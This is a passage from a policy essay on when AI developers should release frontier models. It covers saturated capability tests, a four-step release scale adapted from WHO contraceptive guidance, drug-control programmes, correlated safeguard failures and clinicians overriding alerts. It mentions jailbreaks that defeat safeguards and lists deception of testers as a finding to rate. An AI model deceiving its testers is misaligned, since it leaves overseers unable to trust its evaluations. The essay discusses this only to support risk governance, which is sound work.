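- On questions about failed virology experiments, it scored no higher than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.
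- On correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it was the best model tested, but it scored below the median expert's 42%.
- On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The testers had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong.
- Seven experts who tried it saw substantial benefits for people with laboratory experience, but it also made mistakes that could cost a semi-experienced person months.

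OpenAI argued that each recent improvement looked minor, but that several together could carry a model across the threshold. This is a good reason for precaution, because a developer that compared each model only with the one before it might never notice that the threshold had been crossed.

OpenAI then repeated the precaution for GPT-5 in almost the same words. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary, points out that ChatGPT agent was the first case in which OpenAI's safety claim depended on safeguards as well as on a lack of dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* applied the same kind of reasoning to Astra at a higher threshold.

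### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had been uncertain about its models' biological risk for nine months. It explained that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

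Slower studies have not resolved the uncertainty, partly because stronger models appear before the studies end. Such studies can help show danger but are a poor way to exclude it. Suppose a laboratory trial takes nine months and a stronger model arrives every three months. If the trial shows that the old model was dangerous, the newer ones probably are too. If it finds little effect, the developer still doesn't know whether the newer ones are dangerous.

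The ambiguity also made it harder to achieve one of the original purposes of Anthropic's policy, which was to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic found that being unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold gave it a weak case to present to them. Even if a suspicion is enough for a company to protect its own model, the company will struggle to convince rivals to spend money because of it.

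### When every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every new model gets a top score. The developer then cannot use it to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Suppose again that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that every dangerous model "passes" a test, meaning that it scores high enough to cause concern. If f is the share of safe models that also pass, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

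0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × f)

As models improve, f rises:

| Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Share of all models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% | 55% |
| 80% | 12% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

In the last row the probability equals the prior of 10%, so the developer has learned nothing from the test. The prior may be rising as models become more capable, but evidence for that has to come from outside the test. The only remaining use for a saturated test is with small models, where a failure gives the developer good reason to think the model is safe.

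A test that every model fails has the same problem. When OpenAI ran a simulated attack on an online retailer's network, none of its models could complete it, even with hints. OpenAI therefore also counted the intermediate steps each model reached as a rough measure of progress.

If a pass means that the developer cannot exclude the capability, an absolute "cannot exclude" rule forbids 28% of models at first and eventually all of them as the tests saturate, as shown in the last column of the table. Each more capable model is likely to be harder to clear than the last. Once the rule forbids every model, the developer can stop releasing models for good, ignore the rule or rewrite it.

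Anthropic gave the zone of ambiguity as one of three reasons for rewriting its policy, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at higher levels that it could not easily provide alone. The old policy had also placed the burden of proof on the company at one research threshold. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the commitment to make that case.

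If a rule required extra safeguards only after a dangerous capability had been shown, neither Claude Opus 4 nor ChatGPT agent would have needed them, because neither company had shown that its model was dangerous. Better evidence might not have arrived in time. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to detect a large effect reliably. For biological weapons, an attack might be the first evidence clear enough to trigger the rule.

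### Remedies and their costs

A provisional trigger, like those of 2025, requires safeguards but allows release. The safeguards use computing power and block some requests, and users get nothing in return if the model is harmless. The trigger may also leave open whether the model has the dangerous capability, because a company with safeguards in place has less reason to pay for a study that would settle the question. It works only where suitable safeguards exist, since without them it would amount to a ban.

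Adding an expiry date would make the developer revisit the question. Retesting sometimes rules out a suspected problem. One of the nine patients in Santiago, for example, had an abnormal clotting result that did not recur. But someone has to decide what happens if the evidence is still unclear on that date. The developer can simply wait if the safeguards then lapse, and the old problem returns if release becomes forbidden. A sensible compromise would keep the safeguards and forbid the next release until the developer has run new tests and published the results. The developer would have to pay for repeated testing, and with a new model every few months, it would have to rely mostly on quick tests, which are the most likely to be saturated.

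Harder tests can separate models again. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges with a more difficult one, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. The new scores were not comparable with the old ones, so OpenAI had to retest two earlier models to get a baseline. A developer that has tied a threshold to a test score would also have to choose a new number, and could choose a lenient one. The harder test will eventually saturate too, and it may measure the wrong thing. A novice trying to make a known pathogen may not need the rare expertise that the hardest biology questions cover, so a model could fail those questions and still be dangerous.

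The developer can also assume that the model is dangerous and ask whether the safeguards hold, which is easier to check. But safety then depends entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its bug bounty and other testing had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it fixed. It aimed to respond to new ones within days to weeks, which might be all the time an attacker needs. The developer still has to estimate how dangerous the model could be. To bring the added risk below one point, safeguards must prevent more than 80% of a five-point risk, but more than 98% of a 50-point one.

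These remedies can be combined in one absolute criterion. If a developer cannot show that the probability of a model having a dangerous capability is below a stated figure, say 1%, it must treat the model as having that capability. It may then release the model only with safeguards adequate for that capability, and must repeat the assessment for each new model. An unclear test result would therefore prevent release only if the safeguards were inadequate. The rule would still work after every test had saturated, because a developer could keep releasing models as long as its safeguards remained adequate.

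Downloadable weights need a stricter rule. A provisional trigger is useless once the weights are published, so the developer has to make a final decision while the evidence is still unclear. With the figures above, a 20% chance of the capability would be enough to forbid publication. But the developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later if better tests cleared it. People could use the model in the meantime, so waiting would sacrifice much less of the model's benefit than a ban, and a probability well below 20% would justify waiting.

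## Weighing the criteria that do not forbid release on their own

A relative criterion is useful only if it can change what the developer does. If a developer notes a risk, declares that the benefits outweigh it and releases the model as planned, the weighing is a formality. The best protection against this is to decide in advance what each kind of finding should lead to. The World Health Organization (WHO) has done this in its family planning guidance since 1996, using a four-category scale.

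Most of that scale applies to AI releases, as does the practice of allowing something dangerous under strict conditions. The medical analogy is weaker on two points, because controls on a model can fail for every user at once and most of the people a release endangers have never agreed to the risk.

### The WHO categories

WHO rates contraceptive methods against a long list of medical conditions and personal characteristics. WHO's *Medical eligibility criteria for contraceptive use* (2017), the fifth edition of the guidance, uses four categories:

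| Category | Meaning | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No restriction on the method | Use it in any circumstances |
| 2 | Advantages generally outweigh the risks | Generally use it |
| 3 | Risks usually outweigh the advantages | Avoid it unless better methods are unavailable or unacceptable |
| 4 | Unacceptable health risk | Do not use it |

Category 4 is an absolute contraindication. Categories 2 and 3 are both relative, but the balance usually favours using the method in category 2 and avoiding it in category 3. A doctor therefore starts with a presumption for or against the method and needs a reason to depart from it. A plain list of cautions would not provide that presumption.

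Each rating applies to a particular combination of condition and contraceptive method. For example, in the first six weeks after giving birth, a breastfeeding woman is in category 4 for the combined pill, which contains an oestrogen and a progestogen. She is in category 3 for progestogen injections, but only category 2 for progestogen-only pills and implants.

The rating can also depend on whether a woman is starting the method or already using it. A woman with chlamydia is in category 4 for having an intrauterine device fitted, but category 2 for keeping one she already has. For migraines without aura, the rating is stricter for continuing than for starting. A woman under 35 who has them is in category 2 for starting the combined pill, but category 3 if they begin while she is taking it, presumably because the pill may be causing them.

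WHO kept the scale in its sixth edition, though it revised some of the ratings. According to the web annex to WHO's *Medical eligibility criteria for contraceptive use* (2025), most of the evidence behind the recommendations it reviewed was low or very low quality. AI developers can therefore use a scale like this without waiting for excellent data. But WHO chose not to label its recommendations "strong" or "conditional", to avoid confusing people who knew the four numbers, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether a 3 is well supported or doubtful. A developer should publish its confidence beside each rating.

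### Alternatives and combinations

A doctor can't apply category 3 without knowing what other contraceptives the patient could use. WHO quotes US figures showing that 9% of women using the pill become pregnant unintentionally in the first year of typical use, compared with 18% using male condoms and 0.05% using one brand of implant. A woman in category 3 for the pill loses no protection if she can switch to the implant, but if she can get only condoms, her chance of an unintended pregnancy doubles. Doctors in two towns could therefore reasonably prescribe differently for the same health condition if the available contraceptives differ.

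WHO applies similar reasoning to missing information. It would like every woman to have a blood pressure check before starting the combined pill, and studies have found more heart attacks and strokes among women who did not have one. But some clinics cannot measure blood pressure, and many of these are in places where pregnancy is dangerous and few other contraceptive methods are available. WHO advises these clinics not to withhold the pill for that reason alone.

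Category 3 also requires careful clinical judgement. Where such judgement is scarce, as in some community services, WHO reduces the scale to "yes" for categories 1 and 2 and "no" for categories 3 and 4. Some women are then refused a method that a doctor would have allowed, but staff do not have to make judgements they are not trained to make.

Several conditions together can raise the category. In the first 21 days after birth, a woman who is not breastfeeding is in category 3 for the combined pill. If she also smokes or has just had a caesarean, she is in category 4, because each adds to her risk of a blood clot. For the next three weeks, either of these risks puts her in category 3 instead of category 2.

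WHO nevertheless warns against "simple addition", so two conditions in category 2 do not necessarily put a woman in category 3. The doctor has to consider whether the conditions contribute to the same harm. Smoking and a recent birth, for example, both raise the risk of blood clots.

### A four-step scale for releases

An AI developer could use a similar scale. The outer cut-offs below, 0.01% and 1%, come from the break-even calculation.

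| Step | Added probability of catastrophe | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01% | Releases the model as planned |
| 2 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Releases it with named precautions |
| 3 | 0.1% to 1% | Withholds it unless no safer option offers the benefit, then releases it only under conditions of use |
| 4 | Above 1% | Does not release it |

The line between steps 2 and 3 is the point where someone who puts the loss from a catastrophe at about 1,000 times the benefit of release would switch between supporting and opposing release. On a logarithmic scale, 1,000 is the middle of the assumed range of 100 to 10,000. Harms that build up through many small incidents can be rated using the same steps. An expected loss of 0.1% of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on that line.

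As with contraceptives, the rating should belong to a finding and a form of release together. The ratings in this table are invented, but they show how the form matters:

| Finding | Vetted users | Public access through servers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest help for novices in biology, short of a dangerous capability | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dangerous cyber capability, with adequate safeguards where the developer hosts the model | 2 | 3 | 4 |
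| Deception in tests, cause unknown | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Restricting access lowers the rating for biology and hacking because the danger there comes from the user. It does less for a model that deceives its testers, since the model could deceive honest users too.

The benefit of a release is only what the model adds to the tools people already have. If an older, safer model already provides 90% of the benefit, the new one adds only the remaining tenth, and every cut-off on the scale falls to about a tenth of its value. An added risk of 0.05% would then belong in step 3 instead of step 2. The safer alternative could also be a narrower form of the same model, or the same model released two months later.

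A finding made after release may need a different rating from the same finding made before it, as with migraine. If criminals are already using a model, the developer no longer has to guess whether anyone would misuse it. But withdrawing a model can harm people who depend on it, so the developer might restrict the dangerous ability and leave the rest available.

Step 2 needs especially careful wording because it is the easiest to satisfy on paper. The FDA tells drug manufacturers to avoid uninformative warnings such as "use with caution" and to name a specific action, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring. It also discourages words like "rare" in favor of a numerical range. "We will monitor biology requests closely" would fail that standard, but a promise to review every flagged biology conversation within 24 hours would meet it, and an auditor could check whether the promise was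 kept.

Outsiders can also judge the weighing by the developer's record. If ten releases in a row triggered relative criteria and none was delayed, restricted or given a new safeguard, the weighing was probably a formality. A developer that lacks the time or the independent reviewers for step 3 should follow WHO's two-answer version and treat a triggered relative criterion as a prohibition.

### Selling a dangerous drug under controls

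Step 3 relies on conditions of use, which are well developed in US drug regulation. A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety programme that the FDA requires when a label is not enough to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* explains that without the programme, the FDA would not approve the drug or would withdraw it. The FDA decides whether a drug needs a REMS. The manufacturer then proposes the details and runs the programme once the FDA has approved it.

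FDA's *What's in a REMS?* lists the strictest controls. The FDA can limit a drug to trained or certified prescribers, to certified pharmacies, or to hospitals that can handle an emergency. It can also require that patients have a test result before each supply, be monitored during treatment and be enrolled in a registry. Lemtrada, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is available only in hospitals and infusion centres because the infusion can cause life-threatening reactions.

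The iPLEDGE programme for isotretinoin combines several of these controls. According to Healio (2019), even wholesalers must register. The Harvard Gazette reports that each month the patient repeats the pregnancy test, the doctor enters the result and the pharmacist obtains authorisation before supplying the drug.

It is hard to tell how much iPLEDGE has achieved. Pregnancies reported to the FDA peaked at 768 in 2006, the year the programme took effect, and ranged from 218 to 310 a year after 2011. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that 0.65% of women taking the drug became pregnant in 2006 and 0.33% in 2009. But an earlier study put the rate at 0.29% under the previous, looser programme. This comparison may understate iPLEDGE's effect, because a compulsory registry probably finds pregnancies that a looser system would miss. An AI developer that wants to know whether a control works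 should start measuring misuse before introducing it and use the same method afterwards.

Controls also burden patients and doctors, and a regulator can remove the parts that seem least useful. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* describes changes that the agency approved in February 2026, which took effect 180 days later. Patients may now take pregnancy tests at home during and after treatment if their doctor agrees, but tests before treatment must still be done in a medical setting. Patients who miss the seven-day window for collecting the drug no longer have to wait 19 days, and doctors no longer have to record monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant.

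An AI developer usually decides for itself whether its conditions of use are strict enough. A faithful copy of the US system would need an outside body to approve those conditions.

### Staged release, vetted users and monitoring

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the access controls that AI developers use or are studying, including staged deployment, identity checks, and tiered access to different abilities. Developers usually combine these controls with refusals and monitoring. A model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably may need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

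In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and admits more as evidence comes in. This is a good way to find common problems. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a first stage of 10,000 users will almost certainly reveal it. But if one user in a million would try to build a weapon, the same stage has only about a 1% chance of including one, and a patient attacker could wait for the wider release. A first stage without incidents is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic misuse, unless the developer pays experts to attack the model during it.

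Vetting reduces the number of people who could misuse the model and makes the remaining users easier to trace. But someone's identity and employer are easier to check than their intentions, and a thief could use a vetted person's account. Vetting also favours large organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have as much need as a bank for a model that finds flaws, and may have more trouble proving it.

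Monitoring helps only if the developer can act before the harm is complete. Someone trying to make a pathogen might need months, which leaves time to close the account and notify the authorities, although the developer cannot take back advice the model has already given. A cyberattack could be over before anyone reads the monitoring alert.

For misuse in biology, vetting is probably the most valuable of the three controls because it works before the model has disclosed anything. Staged release is more useful for accidents and unexpected model behaviour.

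### When a control fails for everyone

The controls on isotretinoin mostly fail one patient at a time. Suppose 100,000 patients each have a 0.1% chance of a pregnancy that the programme should have prevented. About 100 such pregnancies will occur, almost certainly between 70 and 130. The programme's managers can count them, look for patterns and adjust the rules.

Now suppose a safeguard protects a model with 100,000 users and has a 0.1% chance of failing completely. The expected number of unprotected users is again 100, but the actual number will be either zero or, with a 0.1% chance, all 100,000. A jailbreak that someone posts online works for anyone who copies it, so the safeguard's good record before the posting would have given little warning.

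iPLEDGE has had one failure that affected its users in bulk. In December 2021 it moved to a new computer platform, and many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not get into their accounts. A month later, the manufacturers were still working on the problem. But a pharmacist who could not obtain authorisation could not supply the drug, so patients lost treatment and the restriction on the drug remained in force. Engineers call this failing safe. An AI developer can build in the same property by making the model stop answering questions about pathogens whenever the classifier that screens them is down. This would not help with a jailbreak, because the classifier would appear to be working normally.

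Central control also has an advantage. When the developer of a hosted model fixes a jailbreak, every later conversation is protected, whereas iPLEDGE has to rely on thousands of separate clinics and pharmacies. If the weights were downloadable, the jailbreak would still work across copies of the model, but the developer could not apply the fix to all of them.

### Safeguards that miss the same attacks

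Developers often defend their conditions of use by pointing to several layers of protection. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, so the second safeguard adds no protection.

Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each safeguard misses a share m of attacks and the correlation between their failures is r, the share that gets past both is

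m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit. At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many attacks get through as the developer would expect from multiplying the two figures.

Safeguard failures are probably somewhat correlated. If a developer trains both its model and its classifier on the same examples of dangerous requests, a request in an obscure language or a private code may get past both. A stolen account could defeat vetting and also weaken monitoring, if the developer watches trusted users less closely. Safeguards of different kinds, such as a classifier and a limit on who has access, are more likely to fail separately.

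The developer can measure the overlap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the first safeguard, and the developer then runs those 100 against the second. If about ten succeed, the failures look independent, but if 60 succeed, the second safeguard adds little. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both singly and together, partly because parts that work alone can create new weaknesses when combined.

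Attackers also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if the developer also limits attempts, for example by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests.

### Points, escalation or a written case

Overlap is also a problem when a developer weighs several findings at once. Suppose an attacker must complete two stages, each with a 10% chance of success. One finding is that a model doubles the first chance, and another is that it doubles the second. The effects multiply, so the overall chance rises from 1% to 4%. If the two findings came from different tests of the same skill, the second would add almost nothing. Findings about unrelated harms, such as epidemics and cyberattacks, fall between these cases, and the developer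 can roughly add the probabilities of the harms.

A points system cannot easily make these distinctions. Suppose a developer gave each finding points equal to its step number and added them up. Two findings at step 2 would score the same as one at step 3 and one at step 1. But if each finding in the first pair added 0.03 percentage points of risk, and those in the second pair added 0.3 and 0.003, the second pair would be about five times as dangerous. Points are quick to use and consistent, so they may help the developer decide which findings to examine first, but it should add probabilities to judge the total risk.

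Another option is to move the release up a step whenever a model triggers at least two criteria. This rule is easy to check and hard to argue with, but its results depend on how long the list is. If each criterion has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model would trigger at least two of them 26% of the time with ten criteria and 61% of the time with twenty. A developer could also avoid escalation by merging two criteria into one.

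The third option is a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Ideally, an independent third party examines the case before it goes to the decision-makers.

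A safety case can deal with overlap because its author must explain how the findings and safeguards fit together. The argument must address the risk that remains, not only describe what the developer did. The case's scope also limits how long it stays valid. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and must write a new case once the model has improved by more than that.

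Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A long safety case could easily become the formality that relative criteria are supposed to avoid.

The escalation rule and the safety case work best together. Any finding at step 3, or any two at step 2, would require the developer to write a safety case and have an outsider review it. The rule would only trigger this work, so a false alarm would lead to some weeks of extra effort rather than a blocked release. If the reviewer is not convinced, the release stays at the higher step.

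### Risks to people who never agreed

Doctors can leave much of the weighing in category 3 to the patient, since women may differ on whether to accept a higher risk of a clot to avoid a pregnancy. If an AI release led to an engineered epidemic, most of the people it killed would have had no choice about accepting that risk.

The break-even formula does not capture this difference, because it adds up benefits and losses regardless of who receives them. A release could pass even if all the benefits went to one group and all the risk to another. Some imposed risk is unavoidable. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians who have not consented, and societies generally respond with speed limits, compulsory insurance and courts rather than letting each driver decide how much danger is acceptable.

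Medicine becomes more cautious when someone other than the patient bears the risk. The first part of WHO's *Medical eligibility criteria for contraceptive use*, fifth edition, explains that breastfeeding women should generally not have progestogen injections in the first six weeks after birth because of possible harm to the infant. Studies had generally found no harm to infants' growth or health, but they were poorly suited to detecting long-term effects, and animal data suggested that progesterone affects the developing brain. WHO judged that these theoretical risks might outweigh the benefits, particularly where women had many other methods to choose from. A theoretical risk to a third party was therefore enough for category 3, but not for category 4. The same rule would suit AI risks that rest mostly on argument, such as a permanent loss of control.

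Vaccination is a closer model for a release because it affects people other than the patient. They usually benefit, since a vaccinated person is less likely to infect them. But the traditional smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that can spread to other people from the recipient's skin. Eczema makes that infection much more dangerous, so in 2003 US health authorities advised that, except in an emergency, people should not have the vaccine if someone in their household had eczema, even if they themselves consented.

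Releasing a model, like prescribing an antibiotic, can help the user while putting other people at risk. Each course of antibiotics helps one patient and slightly increases the chance that resistant bacteria will later infect somebody else. No single prescription does measurable damage, so a doctor who considered only the patient would prescribe too many. Health authorities therefore set rules for whole populations. WHO, for example, sorts antibiotics into groups called Access, Watch and Reserve, and keeps the Reserve group for infections that resist other drugs. A developer does something similar when it limits a model's most dangerous abilities to people with a demonstrated need.

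In both areas, public bodies make the main decisions, and many countries compensate people injured by vaccines. An AI company that adopts the medical scale without public decision-making or compensation asks third parties to trust a judgement they have no part in. At a minimum, the outsiders who review a step 3 release should include representatives of the public who do not earn money from the model.

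### When a rival's model is just as dangerous

The choice between total and marginal risk can determine which step a finding belongs in. Suppose a model would add 0.5 percentage points of risk if it were the only one of its kind, but a rival has already released an equally capable model. The developer might argue that attackers will just use the rival's model, so its own release adds almost no risk. The Frontier Model Forum leaves room for this argument when it says that acceptable risk depends partly on "the broader risk landscape", and some clauses in current frameworks explicitly allow it.

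The argument is strong because a developer that withholds its model does not prevent a harm that attackers can already cause, and its users lose the benefits. If the rival is careless, a better-protected product could reduce the total risk by drawing users away from it. Counting the full danger against every later model would also favor whichever company released first, which is often not the most careful one.

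But an equally capable model may still add risk. Suppose that each company's safeguards miss 10% of attacks, and that these failures are independent. An attacker who can try both models will then succeed 19% of the time. With ten such models the figure is 65%. The second release adds no risk only if every attack that works on it already works on the first. Overlapping failures therefore reduce the added risk here, whereas they were the problem in the earlier result about layers of protection. The developer can test its claim by trying the attacks that succeed on its own model against the rival's, if the rival's terms and the law allow it.

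The developer also has to treat the benefits consistently. If the rival's model already gives attackers most of what they want, it probably gives everyone else most of what they want too. Someone who puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 times the benefit of the first model has a break-even probability of about 1%, so they would accept that model's 0.5 points of risk. If a second model adds only 0.2 points of risk but a tenth of the benefit, their break-even probability falls to about 0.1%, and they should refuse it even though it adds less risk than the first.

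Marginal reasoning can also leave nobody responsible. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make little difference while the other remained available, even though withdrawing both might make a large difference.

Antibiotics are a medical parallel. Health authorities do not accept widespread resistance as a reason to prescribe them freely. One more unnecessary course may do little extra damage at that point, but every doctor can make the same argument, and resistance results from many such decisions. The drug is also less useful once resistance is widespread, just as a second model brings less benefit.

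An existing danger is a good reason to accept a risky treatment if the treatment reduces that danger. In a smallpox outbreak, for example, US advice would allow vaccination for exposed people who should normally avoid the vaccine, because it protects them from the disease. Similarly, a rival's hacking model is a good reason to give defenders a similar model to repair their systems with, but a much weaker reason to give everyone the same ability.

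A reasonable rule would require the developer to report both figures and allow it to lower a finding from step 3 to step 2 because of a rival's model, but never to lower a finding from step 4. The developer would have to show that the rival's model is already available, that attacks on the two models overlap, and that it has reduced its estimates of the benefits as well as the risks. This is stricter than the break-even formula, which counts only added risk at every step. The strictness is worthwhile because a mistake at step 4 could be catastrophic, and the company making the comparison wants to release its model.

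## Overriding a criterion and revising the list

An AI developer with a list of release criteria also needs rules for setting a criterion aside and for changing the list. The developer itself holds most of the powers that medicine divides among different people. A manufacturer and a regulator settle what a drug's label says, and a doctor who works for neither decides whether to prescribe. If the patient comes to harm, a court or a licensing board can examine the doctor's decision.

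Doctors override most of the drug warnings they see, often for good reasons, so overrides alone don't show that a system has failed. But the medical evidence favours keeping the list short, requiring consultation with a second person, and having someone else read the reasons for each override. Revising the list needs stronger safeguards than overriding a criterion because one revision affects every later release.

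### How often doctors override warnings

Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors when they order a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, for example because it interacts with another drug. The doctor can usually cancel the order or override the alert. Van der Sijs began studying these alerts after doctors at a Dutch university hospital complained about too many useless alerts and admitted to overriding alerts without reading them (*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2009).

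In a 2006 review of 17 papers, included in the thesis, van der Sijs and three colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in the studies that measured overrides. Doctors overrode some serious alerts almost as often as minor ones. At one hospital, they overrode 85% of low-level contraindication alerts and 73% of high-level ones, though only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. At another, the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% in five years.

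Later reviews give similar figures. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

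It is much less clear how many of these overrides were mistakes. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Some of that spread must come from the reviewers, because each research team defined "appropriate" for itself. Many teams accepted "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, although it is a good reason only if the doctor then monitors the patient.

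Even well-chosen alerts produce many justified overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had screened out the least important interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. The others put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

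Few researchers have checked what happened to the patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, and only five assessed clinical outcomes. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five looked for adverse drug effects, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in them.

### Blocks, passwords and shorter lists

Hospitals have tried several ways to make doctors take the important alerts seriously. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two medical centres that used the same interaction checker. One showed all its alerts the same way, while the other sorted them by severity and blocked any order that triggered the most severe kind.

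Doctors at the second centre accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the first, but this mainly shows that the block worked. They also accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, which they could have overridden, compared with 10% at the first centre. The two centres may have differed in other ways, but the higher acceptance of moderately severe alerts suggests that people pay more attention to a warning when the list separates it from trivial ones.

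Blocks can also harm patients. In a randomised trial at two medical centres in Philadelphia, researchers tested an almost complete block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary warnings. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed immediately.

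At a Japanese hospital, a doctor who wanted to override a contraindication had to contact the hospital pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and then select a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 cases in a year after merging repeated alerts. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 of these and overrode the alert in 111 (65.3%).

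The medical records showed no harm from the 111 overrides, but with a sample that small, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 2.7%. The recorded reasons were useless for review because the doctors had nearly always chosen "others" from the menu. The conversation with the pharmacist may have been more useful than the form. Some of the orders doctors cancelled were for dangerous combinations, although Nasuhara and colleagues could not tell how often a pharmacist's explanation had changed a doctor's mind.

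Shortening the list helps less than one might hope. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that kept only its severe interaction alerts. The share of orders that set off any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. These figures imply about 22,600 fewer interrupted orders in five months, and a fall in accepted alerts from roughly 3,300 to 2,900. The change was probably worthwhile, but doctors still overrode more than nine in ten alerts.

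### What this means for a list of release criteria

A long list of weak criteria can protect people less than a short one that misses something. Suppose that a long list raises 100 alarms, five of them about real dangers, and that reviewers have become so used to false alarms that they override 90% at random. On average they will act on half of one real danger. Now suppose that a shorter list raises ten alarms and misses one of the five dangers. If the reviewers act on all ten, they will catch four. (These figures are invented, and the hospital that cut its alerts shows that reviewers may not become so attentive.)

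For frontier developers, precedent seems a greater danger than the alert fatigue seen in hospitals. Once a company has waived a criterion for three releases without visible harm, anyone who wants to enforce it at the fourth will have to explain what has changed. Alert fatigue is unlikely because a developer releases only a few major models a year and can spend days on each finding, while a doctor may see dozens of alerts in a shift.

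A record of overrides can show whether the fault lies with the criterion or with the person applying it. If independent reviewers agree with nearly every override of a criterion, the criterion is probably poor and the developer should revise it. Poly and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to start revising the types of alert that doctors mostly override for good reasons. If the reviewers usually disagree with the overrides, the developer should keep the criterion and look at who is making the decisions.

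### Metformin: a revision that took years

Doctors usually prescribe metformin first for type 2 diabetes. The kidneys remove it from the body, and doctors feared that in people with poor kidney function it would build up and cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous accumulation of acid in the blood. The US label therefore contraindicated metformin for men with a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre and for women with a level of at least 1.4.

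Creatinine is a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys clear it, so a high level suggests that they are working badly, but the level also depends on how much muscle a person has. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, is a better measure. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, age and sex, and at that time they also used race.

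Creatinine level and eGFR can rank patients differently. Under a standard formula of the period, a 30-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 1.5 has an eGFR of about 55, and a 75-year-old white woman with a level of 1.3 has an eGFR of about 40. The old label ruled out metformin for the man, whose kidneys worked better, and allowed it for the woman.

Doctors outside the FDA pressed it to change metformin's label. According to diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People*, Kasia Lipska and Silvio Inzucchi of Yale led one formal petition and James Flory of Weill Cornell led another, in 2012 and 2013. Inzucchi, Lipska and colleagues also published a systematic review of the danger, *Metformin in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes and Kidney Disease* (2014). By January 2015 the FDA had still not changed the label, and a researcher quoted by Penn Medicine said the contraindication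 was worsening the care of almost a million patients.

The decision came on 8 April 2016, when the FDA (2016) required manufacturers to change their labels. The agency had reviewed the literature and concluded that metformin was safe for people with mildly reduced kidney function and for some with moderately reduced function. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, sets out the new limits:

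| eGFR | Starting metformin | Continuing metformin |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or above | No kidney restriction | No kidney restriction |
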